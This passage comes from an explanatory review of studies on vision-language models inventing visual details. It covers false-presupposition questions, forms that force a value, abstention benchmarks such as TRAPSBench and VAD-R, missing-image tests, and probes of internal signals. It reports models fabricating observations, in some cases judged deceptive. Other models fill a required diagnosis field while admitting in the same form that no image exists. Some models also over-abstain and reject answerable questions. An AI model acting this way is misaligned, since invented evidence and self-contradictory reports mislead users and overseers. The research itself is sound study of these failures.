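- a question about some attribute of the plausible absent object, worded as if it were there (the logo on the cap).

To find plausible objects, the researchers measured how often pairs of objects appear in the same photo, using pointwise mutual information (PMI):

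PMI(a, b) = log [P(a and b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))]

Suppose caps appear in 5% of photos and bats in 4%. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in 0.2% of photos. If they actually appear together in 2%, ten times as many, the PMI is log 10, or about 2.3. For each photo, the researchers added up a candidate's positive PMI scores with everything in the scene. They then took the highest-scoring candidate that was not in the photo.

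The table gives the share of correct answers on the first set of photos. An answer to the question about an attribute counts as correct if it doesn't treat the object as present. The last column is the difference between the two columns before it.

| Model | Present object | Random absent object | Plausible absent object | False presupposition | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 8B | 98.6% | 94.1% | 64.9% | 41.6% | 23.3 |
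| Molmo 7B | 97.5% | 85.6% | 61.2% | 29.1% | 32.1 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 92.5% | 97.9% | 86.8% | 59.3% | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 94.0% | 97.2% | 81.5% | 64.8% | 16.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 94.8% | 91.1% | 54.6% | 6.3% | 48.3 |

The second set of photos showed a similar pattern. A newer model, Qwen3-VL, did better on the false presuppositions, at 81.6%, so the problem seems to be shrinking but hasn't gone away.

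Both questions concern the same object in the same photo, so each difference in the last column is the minimum share of photos in which the model's error depended on how the question was put. Qwen2-VL correctly denied that the object was there in 86.8% of photos but rejected the presupposition in only 59.3%. In at least 27.5% of photos, then, it got the direct question right but answered the other question as if the object were there. LLaVA-1.5 did this in nearly half of the photos or more.

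Not all of that is due to the presupposition, because the form of the answer also changed. The direct questions ended with an instruction to answer just yes or no, which gave the model the correct answer as one of two options. The question about the logo is open-ended, so the model has to reply that there is no cap without being given that option.

The scoring may also make some models look better than they are. GPT-5-mini judged whether each answer implied that the object was there, and it was told to say no if the answer didn't mention the object. A one-word answer such as "Nike" could therefore count as a correct rejection, even though it presupposes that the object is there. The labels for which objects were present also favour Qwen2-VL on the direct questions, because the researchers used that model to settle borderline cases.

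### Whether HalluScope rules out weak vision

Khayatan and colleagues conclude that hallucinations in current models come mainly from instructions and language priors rather than limits of perception. They argue that the models must see well enough because all five recognise present objects and rule out random absent ones with high accuracy (above 85%, except for Molmo's 76.5% on random objects in the second set). Accuracy drops only when the absent object is plausible, and drops further when the question is worded as if the object were present.

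The results support the claim about presuppositions fairly well. They are weaker evidence that vision is good enough, because the language prior gives the right answer to both of the questions meant to test vision. The present object is the one most strongly associated with the plausible absent object, as the bat is with the cap. A model that saw only a blur but could tell that it showed a baseball game would say yes to the bat, no to the statue and yes to the cap. It would score high on the first two questions and low on the third, roughly as LLaVA-1.5 did.

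So poor vision could explain part of the drop on plausible objects, because a model that can't see the batter's head clearly may rely more on what batters usually wear.

The objects are also mostly ordinary things such as bats, belts and chairs. Recognising a bat is little evidence that a model can read the maker's name on it. HalluScope has no questions about details that are in the photo but too small or blurred to make out, and the resolution experiments found that sharper input helps with such details. Its results therefore apply to requests about absent objects. Showing whether the instruction matters as much near a model's perceptual limit would take a different test, such as asking about the logo on a cap that is in the photo, at several sizes, with and without permission to say that it is illegible.

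### Forms that require a value

Many companies want a form that software can read, with fields such as the date, total or serial number, rather than a description of a picture. This form, called a schema, can make some fields required and limit others to a fixed set of values. It can therefore require an answer without any forceful language, and even leave no valid way to abstain.

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested the effect of such forms on 13 language models, using text instead of images. One task shows a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of any reply, and asks what people are saying. Each model answered in three formats:

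1. A few sentences of prose.
2. A form that accepts "insufficient evidence" or an empty value in every field.
3. A form that requires a sentiment from a fixed list, several themes and a representative quote.

The table shows how often seven of the models made up an answer. Most of the figures come from 40 trials.

| Model | Prose | Form with a way out | Form with required values |
|---|---|---|---|
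| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 is the clearest case. It almost always pointed out the missing replies when it answered in prose, and when the form included a way to report the problem, it always used it. When the form didn't, it reported that opinion was "mixed" and listed themes from replies it had never received. Haiku's 0%, by contrast, came from refusing to fill in the form and writing prose instead, which is honest but would break software that needs the completed form.

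The format made less difference for most of the other models because they already invented answers in prose. Eight of the nine open models did so at least 82% of the time. GPT-5.5's change from 2% to 100% is therefore better evidence of the effect of forms than the headline result that ten of the 13 models reached 100%.

A second task, which used records of customer calls that nobody had transcribed, shows that the trouble comes from fields that leave no way to report missing information. GPT-5.5 had to choose the customer's sentiment from a fixed list, and it did so in all 20 trials, typically inferring "frustrated" from the high priority and the number of earlier contacts. It never made up the required quote, because that field accepted any text and the model could write that no quote was available.

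Telling the model not to guess didn't reliably help. An instruction not to infer sentiment cut fabrication in prose from 39% to 4%, but with the required form, GPT-5.5 and three open models still fabricated every time. (This part had only ten trials per model. One open model, Phi-4, did stop completely.)

Some software enforces an output format by blocking every token that would break it as the model writes. The model then can't write "I can't read that", however probable those words are. Usman tried this with five open models, and they fabricated in 98% to 100% of trials. Adding "insufficient evidence" to the permitted values didn't help, since none of the models ever used it for the post's sentiment. Two of them did use it in a less important field, for how controversial the post was, so those two were able to produce the words.

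When a form has no valid way to abstain, 100% fabrication means that the model always filled it in, not that it misjudged the evidence. GPT-5.5's prose suggests that it didn't misjudge the evidence, but anyone reading the resulting database sees only "mixed" or "frustrated".

### Diagnoses without a picture

In a related test, Vohra (2026), in *Hearsay*, told vision-language models that an image was attached, although none was, and asked for a diagnosis in a form with seven fields. The diagnosis field could be left empty. Most versions of the prompt also gave the patient's age, sex and race.

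When the patient was a 65-year-old white man asking about a "skin mole", Claude Opus 4.7 entered melanoma as the diagnosis in 94 of 100 trials. In 62 of those, it also acknowledged in the form's explanation that the image was missing. Someone checking only the explanations would have counted those 62 as refusals, while software reading the diagnosis field would have recorded melanoma.

The results depended heavily on details of the prompt. Claude declined every time if the prompt left out the description of the patient or said "skin lesion" instead of "skin mole". GPT-5.4 made up diagnoses for every type of patient and image, including sarcoidosis in 77 of 100 trials for a chest X-ray of a 32-year-old Black man, without acknowledging in any of them that the X-ray was missing. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in at most 3% of trials for any patient described.

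Vohra's experiment shows that a form and the explanation inside it can contradict each other. It doesn't show that the form caused the invented diagnoses, because no version asked for prose alone and an empty diagnosis was always allowed. The false statement that an image was attached may have contributed just as much. The form may also have affected Claude indirectly, since requiring it switched off the model's usual reasoning step.

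### Blank and illegible fields in real documents

Tests on scanned documents are closer to everyday use, but they generally keep the form fixed, so they can measure how often models fill a field wrongly but not how much the form contributes. In *From Handwriting to Structured Data* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best at leaving empty fields in handwritten forms blank, but it still filled in 7% of them. *UNIKIE-BENCH* (2026) describes a model returning an address that appears nowhere in the document. *Visual Information Extraction from Documents via Classification-Guided Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that plausible but wrong values are a particular problem when a document is blurred, faint or partly covered. This problem is consistent with both weak vision and pressure from the form, since a model that can't read a field still has to put something there.

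Prompts for filling in forms differ in how they handle missing values. *VAREX* (2026) tells models to return an empty value for a missing field. *SO-Bench* (2025) allows an empty value only if the form does. Otherwise, the model should enter the form's default value or, if there is none, a row of # symbols in a text field and the first option in a field with a fixed list. The # symbols are easy to recognise as a placeholder, but the first option looks like a real answer. If a form lists "paid" before "unpaid" and the stamp on an invoice is illegible, a model that follows this rule will record the invoice as paid.

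Scoring rules can also encourage guessing. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for business documents, gives credit for leaving a field empty when the document has no value for it. But when there is a value, an empty field scores the same as a wrong answer, so a model that can see some writing but can't read it loses nothing by guessing.

*RxScribe Bench* (2026), which uses handwritten prescriptions from India, separately scores how many of the hard-to-read fields a model attempts. Because a human annotator managed to read those fields, leaving one empty counts as a failure rather than as caution, even if the model could not read it. On this score, a model does better by entering the wrong dose than by leaving the dose blank.

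## Visual questions that the image cannot answer

A model should leave a handwritten dose blank only when nobody could read it. To test whether a model can tell when to abstain, researchers mix questions that can be answered from an image with questions that can't, and record how often the model abstains on each. In tests from 2026, models rarely abstained when simply asked an unanswerable question, but did so far more often when the prompt mentioned that the image might not show the answer.

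### Scoring both kinds of question

Abstention recall isn't enough, because a model that replies "I can't tell" to everything scores 100%. Combining it with precision in an F1 score doesn't fully solve the problem. TUBench, a benchmark with unanswerable questions about code, geometry, tables and photos, uses F1, and half of its geometry problems are unanswerable. He and Chen (2026) report in *From Knowing to Abstaining* that LLaVA-1.5 13B has an F1 of 64% on the geometry problems and GPT-4o only 20%. Yet LLaVA was right about whether a problem was answerable just 52% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-4o. Calling every problem unanswerable would give an F1 of 67%.

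Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, proposed a stricter score:

score = accuracy × max(0, abstention recall − false abstention)

Accuracy is the share of answerable questions that the model answers correctly, and false abstention is the share of answerable questions that it declines. These are the scores for three imaginary models:

| Model | Accuracy | Abstention recall | False abstention | Score |
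|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always declines | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Never declines | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Declines selectively | 70% | 60% | 10% | 0.35 |

The score penalizes a model twice for declining an answerable question, because doing so lowers accuracy and raises false abstention. It also mixes caution with ability, so a model that abstains perfectly but gets only half of the answerable questions right can't score above 0.5.

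### Filtering out giveaway questions

A model could also do well on some of these tests without comparing the question with the picture. UNK-VQA, MM-UPD and TUBench, three earlier benchmarks, create many of their unanswerable questions by editing. UNK-VQA masks or copies objects in MSCOCO photos and adds or removes details in the questions. MM-UPD deletes options from multiple-choice questions or pairs a question with an unrelated image. TUBench blanks out cells in tables.

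To check whether the edits left traces, He and Chen trained small classifiers to predict, from the text alone or the image alone, whether a question was answerable. On MM-UPD, a classifier that used only the text and answer options got 90% right. On TUBench's tables, one that used only the image got more than 99% right, because the blank cells revealed which questions were unanswerable. UNK-VQA did much better on this check, with the text-only classifier getting 54%, about the same as always guessing "unanswerable". But in all three benchmarks, models are also told that a question might be unanswerable, so the results don't show whether they would point this out unprompted.

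He and Chen's own benchmark, VAD-R (September 2026), uses unedited photographs. They built it in four steps:

1. A Qwen model wrote questions about counts, attributes, positions and text in photos that came with detailed descriptions. After an initial check, 30,386 questions remained.
2. A classifier that saw only the wording predicted which questions were unanswerable. The researchers kept roughly the third on which it did worst, leaving 8,357.
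3. A second Qwen model compared the 4,066 remaining unanswerable questions with their photos and approved 926.
4. The researchers added 926 answerable questions and set aside 300 of the total, half of them unanswerable, as the test.

On the test questions, neither the wording nor the photo alone predicted the label better than chance. The filter may make the test harder than ordinary use, where wording is often a legitimate clue. For example, someone who asks for a device's PIN probably wants something that a photo doesn't show.

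VAD-R is unusually relevant to over-specified instructions. In 52% of its unanswerable questions, the relevant part of the photo is too small or low in resolution, and in 44% something blocks it or it isn't visible for a similar reason. Fewer than 10% concern something absent from the scene. (A question can have more than one label.)

### Models that answer first and doubt when asked

He and Chen gave 11 models each question in two ways. One prompt contained only the question. With the other, the model had to say, yes or no, whether a viewer could reliably answer the question from the image. The table shows the averages and the results for six of the models.

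| Model | Unanswerable questions declined when simply asked | Unanswerable questions recognised when asked to judge | Answerable questions rejected when asked to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models (average of 8) | 11.4% | 78.0% | 22.8% |
| Closed models (average of 3) | 16.3% | 94.9% | 31.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.7% | 49.7% | 23.8% |
| InternVL3 8B | 8.6% | 81.5% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 22.0% | 86.0% | 6.7% |
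| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5% | 96.7% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 9.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 61.6% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 has the highest recall in the third column, but it also rejected most answerable questions. GPT-5.4 mini recognised slightly fewer unanswerable questions and rejected far fewer answerable ones. When simply asked, the open models declined no answerable questions and the closed models declined 2%.

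Subtracting false abstention from abstention recall, as in the TRAPSBench formula, accounts for answerable questions that the models declined. The difference rises from 11 to 55 points for the open models and from 14 to 63 for the closed ones, so the second prompt did more than make the models abstain on every question.

However, as with the mildest Ghost-100 prompt, part of the difference may come from the switch to a yes/no answer. He and Chen suggest that models answer even when they have detected that the evidence is missing, because training mostly rewards them for answering.

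The gap was especially wide for counting. When simply asked, every model declined fewer than 13% of the unanswerable counting questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash declined 48% of the unanswerable questions about text and symbols but only 8% of those about counts. The test had only 21 unanswerable text questions, so the 48% figure is imprecise. Still, models seem particularly likely to invent an answer when asked for an exact count.

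VAD-R relies heavily on Qwen models. Qwen3.6 27B approved the unanswerable questions, decided whether each model's response counted as an answer, and was also one of the models tested. It did best of the 11 when asked to judge answerability, which may partly reflect agreement with its own earlier decisions. A human expert checked 100 of the test questions and found 93 of the annotations correct, so the labels are probably accurate enough to support differences as large as those in the table.

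An "answerable" question may still be beyond a particular model. Qwen2.5-VL 3B gave a fully correct response to only 30% of the test questions, so it got at most 60% of the answerable ones right. Some of the details it was asked about were probably below its perceptual limit, but VAD-R, like RxScribe Bench, would count "I can't make that out" as a mistake.

### Permission to say "I don't know"

TRAPSBench (August 2026) compares prompts without switching to a yes/no question. It consists of 1,404 pairs of short videos, made with a physics simulator. One video in each pair shows enough to answer a question about what happens. The other question has no answer, for one of these reasons:

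- An opaque wall hides the outcome, such as where a ball ends up (202 pairs).
- The video stops before an unpredictable event finishes, such as a tumbling die coming to rest (500 pairs).
- The video is unchanged, but the question asks about something that doesn't exist or that nobody could observe (702 pairs).

Pramono and colleagues tested 16 models. In their standard prompt, they described the model as part of a robot and told it to analyse the scene briefly and give a final answer. In a second version, they also told it to respond "I don't know" rather than guess if there was too little evidence to answer definitively.

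Under the standard prompt, the best overall score was 0.292, from Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the addition, the best was 0.568, from Gemini 3.1 Pro with a low reasoning budget. These averages give equal weight to four sets of questions, and in two of the sets the problem lies in the question. A third set asks models to predict how dice or seesaws will settle, which has little to do with seeing detail. The videos with the wall are the closest to an obscured label or a hidden room number. Here are the results for those videos alone:

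| Model | Abstention recall, standard | Abstention recall, "I don't know" | False abstention, "I don't know" | Score, standard | Score, "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.1% | 75.7% | 6.9% | 0.306 | 0.516 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.8% | 84.3% | 6.6% | 0.127 | 0.630 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 10.7% | 82.7% | 3.0% | 0.076 | 0.635 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 1.3% | 74.4% | 2.0% | 0.007 | 0.589 |
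| GPT-5 mini | 0.2% | 45.0% | 1.2% | 0.001 | 0.333 |

Adding one sentence to the prompt changed the responses of GPT-5 with high reasoning to nearly three-quarters of the unanswerable questions. The videos and questions were the same, so the model must often have had enough information to abstain. Its accuracy on the answerable videos fell only slightly, from 82.2% to 81.4%.

The added sentence lets the model abstain, tells it not to guess, and supplies the words to use instead. The standard prompt favors answering because it demands a final answer. The difference in results therefore shows how much a prompt can affect abstention, but not how often these models would abstain in an ordinary conversation.

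The downside was much smaller than in VAD-R, perhaps because a wall across the scene is more obvious than a detail that is slightly too small. Some smaller models did worse. The addition didn't improve Qwen3-VL 8B's score on the wall videos, and Gemma 4 E4B's false abstention rate rose from 3% to 26% across all four sets.

An answer to one of these questions may be a prediction, such as where a hidden ball would go, rather than an invented observation. To tell which, Pramono and colleagues sorted about 100 unjustified answers from each of six models. Between 87% and 99% described events that the video didn't show, so most did more than predict an outcome without stating the uncertainty.

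Extra reasoning helped some models and not others. On the wall videos, Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 44% of the unanswerable questions with reasoning and 14% without it. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL abstained on 10%, and the ordinary version on 14%. Requiring models to give their reasons and final answer in separate fields made little difference to most models' overall scores. Both fields accepted any text, so models could still abstain.

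### Objects behind other objects

Giving models an option to abstain doesn't always have much effect. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, created indoor scenes in which they could gradually hide an object behind another. They asked eight models multiple-choice questions about the object's position, distance or its size relative to something else. Once less than 5% of the object was visible, the correct choice was "Cannot determine".

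| Model | Correct on answerable questions | Chose "Cannot determine" on unanswerable ones |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 32.3% | 23.3% |
| GPT-4o | 43.7% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.2% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.8% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 63.3% | 51.4% |

GPT-5.4 chose "Cannot determine" slightly less often than random guessing would. The models generally did well when asked whether the object was visible, so failing to notice the obstruction doesn't explain most of these errors. The results were similar on 600 open-ended questions.

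Some of the errors may be less serious than they look. A question about a bookshelf implies that there is one in the room. If the bookshelf isn't in view, a model might reasonably infer that it is behind the large cabinet and therefore further away. The benchmark would still count that answer as wrong.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a prompt that told models to check the object's visibility and the reliability of the viewpoint. With this prompt, GPT-5 mini recognised 30% of the unanswerable questions, up from 8%, but its accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 66% to 55%. This is a worse trade-off than for most of the larger models in TRAPSBench. One possible reason is that many of the answerable questions here involve partly hidden objects, so a cautious model is likely to be unsure about more of them.

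A model that can identify a better photo may still fail to ask for one. In another experiment, the camera angle made the smaller of two objects look larger, or made equal objects look different. GPT-5.4 picked the most useful of five other views 71% of the time when asked to. Its success rate was only 29% when it first had to decide whether it needed another view, counting the cases where it got the size right immediately.

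### Judging whether something is readable

Tripathi's VB benchmark contains direct questions about visibility, such as "Is the sign text clearly readable in this photo?" The prompt includes an instruction not to guess and an option to abstain. But every question in the main score has a definite yes or no answer, so abstaining is never correct and receives only a quarter of a point. VB therefore measures whether models can recognise what a photo shows, a skill they need to abstain at the right time.

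| Model | Abstentions (out of 300) | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78 | 85.1% |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 83.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 80.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 | 68.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 25 | 61.8% |
| InternVL3 8B | 24 | 55.3% |

Answering "yes" every time would be correct for 67% of these questions, so the lower scores are poor. But the models weren't simply saying yes. After a model correctly judged that something wasn't visible or readable, Tripathi showed it a new photo in which that thing was. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised the change only 57% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 66% and GPT-5 79%.

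In these errors, the model fails to confirm something in plain view, which is the opposite of inventing detail. Like the rejections of answerable questions in VAD-R, they suggest that asking about visibility can make a model too cautious. Some could also come from difficulty seeing small text, which would make a model's judgments of its own limits unreliable.

### Questions with no image at all

If researchers remove the image, weak vision can't explain a visual detail in the model's answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a test using questions about scientific charts from the CharXiv benchmark, with every chart removed. OpenAI classified 87% of the responses from o3, its earlier reasoning model, as deceptive, compared with 9% for GPT-5's reasoning version.

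OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks that it couldn't complete, including questions about missing images, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't. The improvement is large, but the test closely resembles the training. The improvement also doesn't seem to have carried over to evidence that is hidden rather than missing. In TRAPSBench, GPT-5 with high reasoning declined just 1.3% of the questions about events behind the wall.

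Later tests also found much higher rates of invented detail when images were missing. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about images in 20 categories and supplied no images. The models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions like those benchmarks often use, most of the models did so 90% to 100% of the time. The invented details included licence plate numbers and expiry dates.

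The two results for GPT-5 aren't directly comparable. OpenAI counted responses that it judged deceptive, while Asadi and colleagues counted any description that gave no sign of doubt or of a missing image. The questions also differed, and a request for a value from a missing chart may be easier to recognise as impossible than a general question about a photo. Together, the results show that training against one kind of missing image doesn't guarantee a low rate of invented answers on others.

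Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image without supplying any images, repeating the request 200 times for each kind. The model proposed diseases much more often than it reported a normal result. Melanoma was among the common diagnoses for a missing skin photo, as in the *Hearsay* experiment.

GPT-5.1 answered fewer benchmark questions correctly when told there was no image and asked to guess than when the prompt let it assume there was one. Answering as if it could see an image therefore sometimes improves a model's score, although it makes the explanation false.

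Missing-image tests also raise doubts about how benchmarks measure accuracy. Across six benchmarks, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy without any images. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that at least one of five models answered 46% of questions correctly with the image removed. Having five attempts makes this easier, since five random guesses at a question with four options would include the right one 76% of the time. The more useful finding is that the image raised accuracy by only 1 percentage point in one subject area and by 77 in another. In some areas, therefore, a correct answer to an "answerable" question is weak evidence that the model used the image, while in others it is strong evidence.

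Other researchers replace the image or compare answers with and without it. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) uses blank pictures, random noise and unrelated images. Its basic prompt tells the model to answer directly with no explanation and, if there are options, to give only a letter. A response passes if a second model finds that it mentions a missing image or any uncertainty. On multiple-choice questions, a model can pass only by breaking these instructions, so the prompt itself pressures it to answer. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's responses with and without the image to estimate which of its answers with the image don't depend on it. Matching answers are only indirect evidence, because a model that uses the image may still reach the same answer it would have guessed without it.

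### The models tested so far

GPT-5.4, tested in *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, is the newest full-size flagship in these comparisons. TRAPSBench includes GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and VB includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. VAD-R includes a newer Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, but only smaller models from OpenAI and Anthropic. None of the four benchmarks has published results for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

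Newer models haven't always abstained more often than older ones. GPT-4o chose "Cannot determine" three times as often as GPT-5.4, and Gemini 2.5 Flash beat Gemini 3.1 Pro in TRAPSBench, but not when the prompt mentioned "I don't know". In VAD-R, Qwen3.8 27B declined 22% of the unanswerable questions and its predecessor, Qwen3.6 27B, 23%. Both declined far more often than LLaVA-1.5, from 2023, which almost never did. The latest flagships can read smaller details than these models, so they may be able to answer some questions that older models couldn't. New tests are needed to show whether they also abstain more often when they still can't make out a detail.

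## Whether the model registers that the detail is missing

A model that makes up the name on a blurred badge may not have registered that the name was illegible, or it may have registered this and given a name anyway. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) formally distinguishes perceptual failures, in which the evidence the model extracts from the image lacks a fact it needs, from process failures, in which the model extracts the fact but gives an answer that doesn't follow from it. When a detail is missing, the fact the model needs is that the detail is missing.

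To find out whether a model registers that a detail is missing, researchers read or change the numbers it computes between the image and the answer. This requires open models, so most of the evidence comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and may not apply to flagship commercial models.

### Describing flowers that aren't there

The waterlily experiment, from *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (January 2026), tested LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro on photos of two to nine objects of the same kind. After a model correctly answered how many objects were in a photo, the researchers told it to "Describe the N + k [objects] in the image", where N is the true number and k is between 1 and 5.

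When an image showed two to four objects, the models usually gave the true number, but they repeated the false one in about 20% to 40% of cases, mostly when it was only one too high. Above four objects, the size of the exaggeration hardly mattered, and the models repeated the false number in up to 80% to 90% of cases. They kept repeating it when the prompt added 10, 20 or 50 objects, although LLaVA-OneVision corrected some of those. When the prompt claimed 52 wine glasses in an image of two, Qwen2-VL described all 52 and invented an arrangement of 13 rows and 4 columns.

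The researchers suggest that models are more likely to repeat a false number when they are less confident in the count. For each photo, they compared the probabilities a model gave to different counts when asked the plain question with whether it later repeated the false number. The correlation was 0.46 for Janus-Pro, 0.37 for Qwen2-VL and 0.10 for LLaVA-OneVision. Squaring these figures shows that confidence accounts for at most about a fifth of the variation in whether a model repeats the number, and for almost none in LLaVA-OneVision.

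The filter may also have let in some lucky guesses. With seven objects, the three models answered the plain question correctly only 48% to 56% of the time, so one right answer isn't strong evidence that a model could count the objects in that photo. That weakens the paper's claim that the hallucinations come from copying the prompt "rather than failures of visual perception".

### Switching off the copying

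To find out how the false number reaches the answer, the researchers disabled parts of the models called attention heads. A language model processes its input in layers, each with many heads. For each token, a head takes information from earlier tokens, which may come from the image or the prompt, and adds it to that token's vector. Some heads specialise in tasks such as copying a word that appeared earlier.

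The researchers disabled, or ablated, a head by replacing its output at every token with its average over all the tokens, so that it no longer passed on anything specific to each token. They ablated one head at a time and recorded how often the model switched from the false count to the true one. They then ablated together the heads whose ablation caused this switch most often, three in Qwen2-VL and ten in each of the other models.

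| Model | Repeats the false number | Gives the true number | Correct on the plain question |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 43% → 1% | 46% → 78% | 77% → 81% |
| Qwen2-VL | 57% → 3% | 38% → 71% | 78% → 79% |
| Janus-Pro | 64% → 10% | 31% → 71% | 80% → 79% |

Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers lowered the first figure by only 2 to 6 points, so the effect was specific to the selected heads. With the selected heads disabled, the model could still produce the true count in most cases.

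The models kept most of their other abilities. Scores on POPE rose by a point or stayed the same, and scores on MM-Vet, a broader test, fell by at most 1.7 points. To check whether the models could still copy when they should, the researchers told them to repeat a sentence if a certain object was in the picture. Only Qwen2-VL got worse at this, dropping from 100% to 96%.

The researchers had chosen the heads for their effect on counting, so they also tested them on a different task, asking the models to describe objects using the wrong colour, such as a purple banana. Disabling the same heads cut the share of responses that went along with the false colour from 99% to 5% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 80% to 20% in Qwen2-VL and from 85% to 45% in Janus-Pro.

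Many of the heads are in the first layer, and Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-OneVision share five of their top ten. These two models have different image encoders but are built on the same language model, Qwen2, so the copying probably comes from the language model. The role of each head is less clear. Janus-Pro's most influential head attends almost entirely to the image, which is odd for a head that supposedly copies from the prompt.

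This is good evidence that wording can override a count the model can give. But it covers only photos that the model had counted correctly, so it shows the effect of the instruction as vision becomes uncertain, not after it has failed. A request for the serial number on a blurred plate also differs in that it contains no false number for the model to copy. Disabling these heads wouldn't make the digits legible, and nobody has tested whether it would make the model more likely to abstain.

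### Information that doesn't reach the answer

A model can also answer a neutral prompt wrongly even when it has the right information. Zhou and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-VL 3B 197 pairs of pictures, such as an ordinary ostrich and one edited to have three legs, and asked how many legs or other parts each picture showed. The model was right about 138 of the ordinary pictures but only 6 of the edited ones.

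Probes are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations to test what information those activations hold. In 49.8% of the cases where the model gave the usual count for an edited picture, a probe on a middle layer assigned the true count a probability above 50%. For the 7B version, the figure was 62.5%. In later layers, the usual count became dominant.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Zhou and colleagues also ran a causal test on the 3B model. While the model processed the ordinary picture, they replaced the vector at the last prompt token with the one from the edited picture, one layer at a time. Swaps in the early and middle layers hardly changed the answer. The effect more than tripled at layer 27 of 36, and almost all of the increase came from that layer's attention step.

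The researchers conclude that the visual evidence has little influence until late in the model, but they swapped the vector at only one position. The true count could already have been present at other positions, with attention bringing it to the last token at layer 27. The total effect was also small. Even a swap at the final layer raised the odds of the true count relative to the usual one by only about 35% on average, so most answers stayed wrong.

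Other experiments show a gap between what a model encodes and what it answers. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), the size of the difference between a model's internal representations of an original and an altered picture barely predicted whether the model would answer from the picture or from its prior expectations (AUROC 0.53, where 0.5 is chance). *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) reports that models' most probable answer changed on only 2% to 11% of a set of altered images, although probes could usually detect the alteration in the image encoder's output. The set contained only images on which the output was known to respond weakly, so the figure doesn't apply to images in general.

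Attention can be misleading too. According to *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025), a model's deeper layers often attend to the right part of the image even when its answer is wrong. For invented objects, however, HalTrapper's maps showed attention spread across the picture, perhaps because an absent object leaves no correct region for the model to attend to.

In all of these experiments the image contained the correct answer, so a model that had encoded three legs could answer "three". A model that has encoded only a blur has no correct name to give. For over-specified instructions, it is therefore more useful to ask whether anything inside the model indicates that the evidence is insufficient.

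### Reading answerability before the model replies

He and Chen looked for such a signal in Qwen2.5-VL 3B, using VAD-R's questions about ordinary photos. They recorded the model's vector at the last token of the prompt, just before it started its reply. From the training questions, they calculated the average vector for answerable questions and the average for unanswerable ones. The line between the two averages gives a direction, and each new question gets a score according to where its vector falls along it:

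score = (h − c) · d ÷ σ

Here h is the vector for the new question, c is the midpoint between the two averages, d is the direction from unanswerable to answerable (scaled to length 1), and σ is the spread of the training scores. A negative score means the vector looks more like those for unanswerable questions.

On the development questions, separate from the training set, the scores at layer 31 had an AUROC of 0.90. Yet open models rarely declined the unanswerable questions when simply asked them.

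He and Chen calculated this direction while the model was judging whether questions were answerable, then applied it while the model was simply answering them. When they applied it to the judging prompt, the AUROC was 0.92, only slightly higher. The signal is therefore present even when no one asks the model about answerability.

Even an AUROC of 0.90 allows a best accuracy of only about 82%, if the scores for answerable and unanswerable questions follow bell curves of the same width. A model that followed the signal would wrongly decline nearly a fifth of the answerable questions. The open models did about as well when asked to judge answerability, so asking them directly may draw out roughly all the information in the signal.

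He and Chen trained the model further to bring its internal scores during ordinary answering closer to those during judging, but its behaviour barely changed. This fits their view that models answer out of a habit learned in training, since the two sets of scores already separated the questions roughly equally well.

### Testing whether the signal is general

A probe might also learn something superficial. In TRAPSBench, which pairs answerable and unanswerable videos, a probe trained and tested on the same kind of video scored a perfect 1.0 from the first layer. It could have done so by detecting a wall that hides the outcome, which wouldn't show that the model treats the wall as a reason to abstain.

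Pramono and colleagues therefore trained each probe on one kind of unanswerable question and tested it on another. They also repeated the test using only the unanswerable cases that the model had answered anyway, together with their answerable counterparts. The table shows some results for Qwen3-VL 8B.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC, all cases | AUROC, cases answered anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
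| Wall hides the outcome | Video stops too early | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Video stops too early | Wall hides the outcome | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Wall hides the outcome | Impossible questions about dice, seesaws and similar scenes | 0.91 | 0.87 |
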